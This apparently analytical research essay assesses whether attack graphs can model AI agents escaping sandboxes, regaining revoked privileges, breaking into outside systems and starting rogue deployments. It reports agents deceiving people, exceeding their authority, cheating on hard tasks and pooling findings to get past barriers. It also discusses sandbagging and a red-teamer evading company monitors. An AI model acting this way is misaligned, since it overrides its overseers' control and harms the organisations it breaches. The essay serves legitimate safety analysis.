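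The attacks used basic or publicly known weaknesses as well as unknown flaws. On 19 July, agents took over a machine using a flaw that was already public, and the Claude models relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Scanning software could have found many of these weaknesses. A team with a complete list of known weaknesses would have stopped some of the attacks, but probably not the step that put OpenAI's agents on the internet.

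In Anthropic's case the inventory was wrong. Both companies believed that the test had no internet connection, and a graph based on that belief would have left out every real organisation. The error was about the network, so adding more attack techniques to the graph would not have fixed it. Somebody could have caught it by trying to reach an outside address.

Agents' mistaken beliefs can also lead an attack graph to omit harmful steps. Some of OpenAI's agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be running the programs they had to exploit, and METR could not find out why. Sheyner and colleagues' graphs contain only steps that belong to some successful attack. If an analyst had defined success as passing the evaluation, the graph would have omitted the break-in at Hugging Face, because it brought the agents no closer to passing. Defenders should therefore define the goal as the harm they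 want to prevent, whatever they think the agent is trying to achieve.

The route also crossed the systems of several organisations, including OpenAI, Hugging Face, a customer of Modal, and a company whose storage the agents used with a stolen login. None of them had an inventory of the others' networks. A graph of OpenAI's network alone would have stopped at the public internet, which is a reason to treat unauthorised internet access as a failure in itself.

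Intruders also lost access they had gained, which most large attack graphs assume cannot happen (the monotonicity assumption). OpenAI's agents lost their administrator rights on 5 July, failed to regain them on 9 July and succeeded on 13 July. At Hugging Face, they lost access permanently. A monotonic graph would have correctly predicted what the agents could eventually reach inside OpenAI, but it would also have predicted that they would keep their access at Hugging Face.

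### Agents that pool what they find

Attack graphs usually follow one intruder. Suppose Anna knows the password to the payroll server, but the office network blocks her computer from reaching it. Her colleague Ben's computer can reach the server, but he doesn't know the password. A graph that starts from either of them alone shows the salaries as safe, even though Ben could change them if Anna told him the password.

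Let R(K) be everything an intruder can reach from a starting set of facts K. If two agents start with K₁ and K₂, then R(K₁ ∪ K₂) contains everything in R(K₁) and R(K₂), and often more. The analyst can allow for cooperation by marking all the agents' starting facts at once, which takes little extra computing. This method assumes that agents share everything perfectly. METR found that they sometimes ignored each other's requests to wait and overwrote each other's work, so the result is a worst case.

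An analyst would have had difficulty knowing that the agents could communicate. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, so an attack-path model based on its design would have shown about 1,200 separate intruders.

Sharing also raises each agent's chance of getting past a barrier. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent one in a thousand chance of finding a way through. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70, though it would be lower for copies of one model, since they tend to fail at the same things. Once one agent succeeds and tells the rest, they can all get through. After one agent found a way to extract secrets from Hugging Face, participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents in contact to over 90%.

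Individual agents also took risks that a lone intruder would avoid. Some deliberately put their own tasks at risk to gather information about the scorer for the other agents. Sheyner and colleagues' calculation assumes that an intruder always picks the action most likely to bring its own success, so it would not predict this. Losing any one agent also mattered little. One agent with a small budget for its task handed its notes to another with a larger budget, and that agent went on to direct hundreds of others.

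### Assuming that a component will fail

The best reply to the problem of unknown flaws is that an attack graph doesn't need to include them. An analyst can assume that a component has failed, for whatever reason, and use the graph to find what an intruder could then reach. OpenAI could have done this for the internal service on 6 July without knowing how an agent would take it over. It would have found that an intruder could reach the internet, because the sandboxes needed access to the service and the service needed internet access to do its job.

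OpenAI has since adopted this approach. Its technical report describes a new design that assumes any single sandbox, service or machine could be compromised, including through unknown flaws, and puts independent controls behind each one. OpenAI had already blocked the sandboxes from using the internal service on 20 July, and it later removed the service from that environment.

The method can measure protection as the smallest number of components that must fail before an intruder reaches the goal. For an agent trying to get from a sandbox to the internet in early July, that number was one. A separate firewall limiting what the internal service could contact would have raised it to two, if the service's administrators could not change the firewall.

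An analyst can easily check what happens when each component fails on its own, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A network with 200 components has 200 single failures, 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. The analyst also has to limit how many simultaneous failures to consider, because if everything fails at once, everything is reachable and the graph doesn't help in choosing between defences.

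Two controls also protect much less than they seem to if the same ability defeats both. If each has a 10% chance of failing, both fail 1% of the time when the failures are independent, but 10% of the time when they always fail together. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, so it is hard to assume that controls will fail independently against a model that is good at finding flaws in general.

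Assuming failure would also have helped with Anthropic's test. An analyst who assumed the isolation had failed would have seen that there was no other safeguard, since the instructions set no limits on where to search and nobody was monitoring the runs live. The method works less well for connections missing from the inventory, because an analyst can only assume the failure of something they know is there.

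The graph also cannot show whether an agent will use the access it has. OpenAI later reran the evaluation with the instructions and harness from its public products, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. The attack paths available to the models could have been the same in both cases.

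## Can attack paths support estimates of risk and safety decisions?

AI developers have often argued that a model is safe to use because it could not complete an attack path even if it tried. With this inability argument, a developer doesn't have to establish what the model is inclined to do. If every route to a harmful goal includes the same step, and the model cannot perform it, the model cannot reach the goal. In the version of the payroll office where both routes start with the helpdesk account, Anna can't change anyone's salary without getting into that account. An analyst who has shown that she can't get in doesn't need to study the later steps.

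### What an inability argument has to show

An inability argument is a claim about a cut set. If the cut set is a single step, the chance of reaching the goal can't be higher than the chance of completing that step. If it has several steps, the chance of reaching the goal can't be higher than the sum of the chances of completing each one, so three steps with a 1% chance each give at most 3%. These limits hold whether or not the steps are independent, which is an advantage over multiplying probabilities along a path. But each chance has to cover all the attempts the model will get at that step, and most tests measure the chance per attempt.

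The argument fails if the analyst's list omits a route. Suppose tests show that a model has a 0.1% chance of completing the step that all the known routes share. The analyst also sees a 10% chance that the list omits a route, and expects that the model would complete such a route half the time. The possible missing route adds 5 percentage points to the estimated risk, about 50 times as much as the tested step, so more testing of that step would hardly change the estimate. OpenAI was in this position on 6 July, when its engineers had closed the only way they knew of to get out of the sandboxes.

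A step can also be required for one goal but not for a closely related one. A closed model needs access to its own weights to copy them, so gaining that access is by definition a cut set for self-exfiltration. It isn't one for autonomous replication in general, because the model might set up a different model whose weights are public, or for a rogue deployment inside the developer's own data centre. A developer who shows that a model can't access its weights has therefore ruled out only self-exfiltration.

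The argument also fails if the test understates what the model can do, which can happen by chance. In tests by Air and colleagues, GPT-5 never produced a working copy in the 47 runs it didn't refuse. A model with a true success rate of 6% would fail 47 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.94⁴⁷ ≈ 0.05), so at the usual 95% confidence level the result rules out only rates above about 6%. To rule out rates above 1%, the team would have needed about 300 runs without a success. These figures apply only to targets as easy as the ones they used.

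A more serious reason is weak elicitation, which means testers do too little to get a model's best performance. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or keeping the best of several attempts, but it thought it unlikely that this had made the scores much too low.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about that policy, quotes a warning threshold from one of the company's later tests. The test had five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, and it reached the threshold with an overall success rate of 50%. This scoring suits an inability argument because the developer wants to notice any sign of the ability. But a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 26%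 on each attempt.

### An inability argument in practice

In 2025, Anthropic made a detailed argument of this kind about sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nine pathways that Anthropic considered. They include self-exfiltration followed by autonomous operation, a persistent rogue deployment inside the company, leaks, and tampering with the training data of future models.

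Anthropic estimated how strongly various factors reduced the risk from each pathway. It also made three general claims that applied to all nine:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

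The first two are claims that the model lacks abilities every pathway was supposed to need. Unlike tests of a particular step, these claims also cover routes nobody has thought of, as long as those routes are long and complicated. But "complex" is vague, and METR objected that Anthropic should have specified which tasks the second claim ruled out, perhaps by their length.

METR also questioned whether the tests had shown Opus 4's full capabilities. It thought a very expensive harness, such as one that let the model vote over 1,000 attempts, might make Opus 4 reliable at many hour-long software tasks. METR did not consider this a serious problem, because such a harness would be impractical and a model would probably need much greater general ability than that to pose a sabotage risk.

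Anthropic and METR also disagreed about deliberate underperformance. Anthropic argued that a scheming model would have little reason to seem weak, since people would then use it less and give it fewer opportunities. METR replied that a model might gain by hiding its abilities and waiting for a better chance. Anthropic added that training had pushed Opus 4 hard towards reliable performance, but METR pointed out that this training might have involved mostly short tasks, in which case the model could still hold back on long ones.

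METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic about all nine pathways and the overall conclusion that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was over whether a model would have to write out misaligned reasoning to act on it, and this only slightly reduced its confidence. The argument was fairly convincing for a model with Opus 4's abilities.

The argument for Claude Opus 4 didn't stay convincing for later models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies in early 2026 were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. That threshold concerns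 research, not escape, but the first of the three claims about Opus 4 relied on the same weakness at long tasks.

### Why a success rate is not a risk

Once a model can sometimes complete a path, a developer needs to know how likely it is to do so in practice. If a model has a 6% chance of success per attempt, for example, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). A low success rate per attempt can therefore still mean a high overall risk when an agent can keep trying without consequences.

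Now suppose that each failed attempt carries a 20% chance that somebody notices and shuts the agent down. Let p be the chance of success per attempt, d the chance of detection and shutdown after a failure, and S the chance of ever succeeding. The agent either succeeds at once, or fails unnoticed and is back where it started, so

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p = 0.06 and d = 0.2, S is 0.06 / 0.248 ≈ 0.24. The chance falls from 95% to 24% even though the model is as skilled as before. Extra attempts no longer help much because the agent gets only about four on average.

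| Chance of shutdown after each failure | Chance of ever succeeding at 6% per attempt | Chance of ever succeeding at 30% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 98% |
| 5% | 56% | 90% |
| 20% | 24% | 68% |
| 50% | 11% | 46% |

Detection helps only if it leads to a shutdown, and OpenAI's alert about network scanning on 27 June did not. If a company notices 20% of failed attempts but shuts the AI down after only a quarter of those, d is 5%, and the chance of success in the example rises from 24% to 56%.

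The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If 6% is an average across targets, with attempts always succeeding on a few and never succeeding on most, 50 attempts at the same target are little more likely to succeed than one. Defenders may also become more alert after each failed attempt. Both effects would lower the agent's chance of success, while learning from its failures would raise it.

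Nobody has measured most of these numbers for a closed model at a real developer. The published success rates come from prepared targets, and developers have released no estimate of how often they would notice a failed attempt or how often a warning would lead them to stop the agent. S also covers only runs in which an agent makes an attempt, so a developer would have to multiply it by the number of those runs to get the expected number of successes. If a company ran agents ten million times a year and one run in a million included an attempt, there would be ten attempts and, at 24%, an expected 2.4 successes. At one run in a billion, the expected number would be 0.0024. An attack graph can't help a developer choose between those rates, because it describes possible routes but not how likely an agent is to attempt them.

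Some figures on propensity exist. For example, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in 0.05% of training episodes. But it did so to make its task easier, so the figure doesn't measure how often it would try to exfiltrate itself.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* tried to assess inclination and opportunity as well as ability. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed companies instead of particular models because a model can do damage inside its developer's systems long before the developer announces its release.

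In the report, METR examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how robust they could make it. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR later clarified that the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

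An attack graph with one goal node would miss this distinction. It would also add little to the analysis of the small deployments. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary from a careers non-profit, explains that agents at such companies often have all the permissions of the employee who started them. An agent that uses those permissions to run a few extra agents has hardly escalated its privileges. At Anthropic and OpenAI, however, two people have to approve access to weights, so the agent would need a right that no single employee could pass on to it. An attack graph represents this sort of barrier well.

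To assess agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. Agents did very well where they could make many small attempts and quickly see which ones worked, but much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR's red-teamer at Anthropic wrote 32 strategies for defeating the company's monitoring, half of them effective and half not, and 80,000 Hours reports that the best internal models did barely better than chance at telling them apart. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs, a poor result on the first of the four abilities in METR's original definition of autonomous replication and adaptation.

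The evidence on motive came mostly from what agents do when a task is too hard. METR found that they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to complete such tasks, or to appear to have completed them. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one difficult programming task. An agent like this might start a rogue deployment just to get more computing power for its task. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power, and it gave little weight to laboratory demonstrations of misalignment. The break-in at Hugging Face four months later closely fits this description of motive.

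To assess opportunity, the red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model. He got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and planning, as they would a model's reasoning. He estimated that a misaligned Claude would be caught within days, or weeks at most, even though the company might well miss any given action. Both can be true because small chances of detection accumulate. With a 1% chance per action, the chance of being caught is about 63% after 100 actions and 95% after 300.

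Part of this case is an inability argument with a firmer basis than a failed test, since a model can fail a test on purpose. METR reports that the design of the most capable models makes it impossible for them to carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. However, a developer could remove this limitation by changing the design, and what a model writes may still mislead a monitor.

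### How far to trust the report, and whether METR has repeated it

The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could remove non-public information about itself. METR mentioned these removals only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement and led it, for example, to leave out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central. METR said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

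The report's conclusions are also in words rather than numbers. "Plausibly" could cover a wide range of probabilities, and a reader can't calculate an expected number of incidents from it. Using words is probably the right choice given how few of the inputs anyone has measured, but it means the report supports a decision such as "improve monitoring before the next generation of models" much better than one that depends on the risk being below a stated figure.

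METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. As of 5 December, METR's front page did not feature a second report. Its more recent assessments of Anthropic have been narrower.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more access but addressed a different question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found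 most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

METR's finding from February and March is therefore still its latest public judgement on rogue deployments across several companies, and models have improved a great deal since then. The July incident also gives some reason to doubt that the finding still holds, since OpenAI's agents regained administrator rights that engineers had taken away. But OpenAI did not yet know what it was dealing with, so its response was not the high-priority shutdown METR had in mind.

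### How companies changed their replication thresholds

A developer can use a test in a safety decision by setting a threshold in advance and committing to act when a model crosses it. The September 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for any model capable of various precursors to autonomous replication. The October 2024 version downgraded replication to a "checkpoint".

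The change drew criticism at the time. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it unsettling that Anthropic had altered the threshold without explaining why, and argued that the new policy defined almost nothing in advance. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the new version did not address self-exfiltration, apart from a brief note about replication. The old version had used the term "containment", which covers both a model exfiltrating itself and a thief stealing it, while the new one referred only to security.

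The second objection is partly a matter of wording. In October 2024, Anthropic also described plans to require several people's approval for access to weights and to grant that access only temporarily. These controls would obstruct a model as much as they would a human thief. They would do less to stop a model from misusing access it legitimately has, and the idea of containment is more useful for that case.

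Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, took effect in July. It has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None mentions replication. The closest is the threshold for misaligned systems, which applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. For such a system, the policy recommends that the developer make "a strong argument" that it will not carry out such sabotage.

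The policy initially accepts an inability argument, allowing the case to be "relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer is expected to add internal restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that its models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage. Replication has thus changed from a result that triggers safeguards to one of several pathways a developer may have to address in its case.

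Anthropic gives a collective action problem as the main reason for the 2026 rewrite. It argues that if one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot promise to do alone. This argument for making fewer unconditional commitments applies to any danger and isn't specific to replication. Anthropic also says candidly that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a threshold has been crossed, which strengthens the critics' complaint that little is fixed in advance.

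The 2026 policy goes further than its predecessors in another respect. Under it, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development at the company and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". In May 2025, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand.

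OpenAI made a similar change in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, according to Air and colleagues.

METR, whose staff helped invent the concept, also gave a replication threshold lower priority. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an AI-written summary of METR's threat model, says METR considered it more important to evaluate adaptation and general autonomy. METR held this view even though it thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of rogue agents.

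There is a good case for METR's choice. Many dangers require general autonomy, so one set of tests can inform decisions about all of them, and a model that can't manage a long task of any kind is unlikely to sustain a population of copies. Models that pose little danger can also cross a narrow replication threshold. In the Fudan study, a model with 14 billion parameters could sometimes copy itself onto an open machine, and few people would want that result alone to trigger a frontier developer's strictest safeguards.

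But general scores don't show where on the path a model fails, and a developer would want to know that before relying on the failure. The companies also relaxed their thresholds while success rates on replication tests were rising steeply. A threshold that combined replication with the developer's own security might have been a better replacement than a general duty to argue that the risk is low, because outsiders could have checked whether a model had crossed it.

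### A detailed graph or a short list of stages

A developer who has to argue that a model is safe can base the argument on a full attack graph of its own systems or on a short list of stages, such as Palisade's eight milestones, and each suits different parts of the argument.

The main advantage of the graph is that other people can trace the reasoning. METR complained that the 2025 sabotage report didn't make clear which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. With a graph, a reviewer can reverse one finding, recalculate, and see whether the goal becomes reachable. Suppose a developer's case depends on a model being unable to obtain a second person's approval. The graph would show every route that the approval requirement blocks, and whether anything else would block those routes if that requirement failed.

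The same calculation helps set priorities. A list can show that a model is weakest at a certain stage, but not that one shared login connects three other stages, so a developer with time to fix five things this month would get more help from the graph.

Keeping the graph accurate takes a lot of work, however. Engineers at an AI company constantly change permissions, add services and start new kinds of jobs. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic took less than a day to fix one of the problems METR's red-teamer found, and the fix would have made any earlier graph that included the problem out of date. If a graph has 200 entries and each has an independent 1% chance of becoming wrong in a given month, the chance that all of them are still right after a month is about 13%. For a list of eight stages, it is about 92%, though the list stays accurate longer partly because it contains less detail.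 Software can update much of a graph automatically, but somebody still has to maintain the rules for what each action requires.

A detailed attack path can also make a guess look like a measurement. Suppose a path has ten steps and each estimated probability could be half or double the true value. If the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. If the estimates are all too high or all too low, as they might be when they all come from equally easy tests, it will be wrong by a factor of about 1,000. A figure such as 0.3% from such a calculation is more likely to mislead a board of directors than the word "unlikely". Using the graph only to compare defences, or reporting the result as a range, avoids most of this problem.

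A developer also has to decide who may read the graph. A complete and accurate graph of its systems would help anyone who wanted to break in, and a model might come across it too. The short list can be public because it reveals almost nothing about a particular company. But if the developer publishes only the list, outsiders have to trust the graph without seeing it, and the graph is the part of the argument they most need to check.

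Independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's could examine a detailed attack graph in private, test parts of it, and publish the stages with their judgement of each. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a team from METR this kind of access, because it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that private examination is enough. She led METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, but the essay gives her own views. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and argues that people can't develop safety standards if they must rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Her objection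 also applies to attack graphs. An auditor could check that a graph matches a developer's network, but there is no agreed standard for how completely it must list the routes, how hard testers must try to make a model succeed, or how low the resulting chance of success must be before the model may run.
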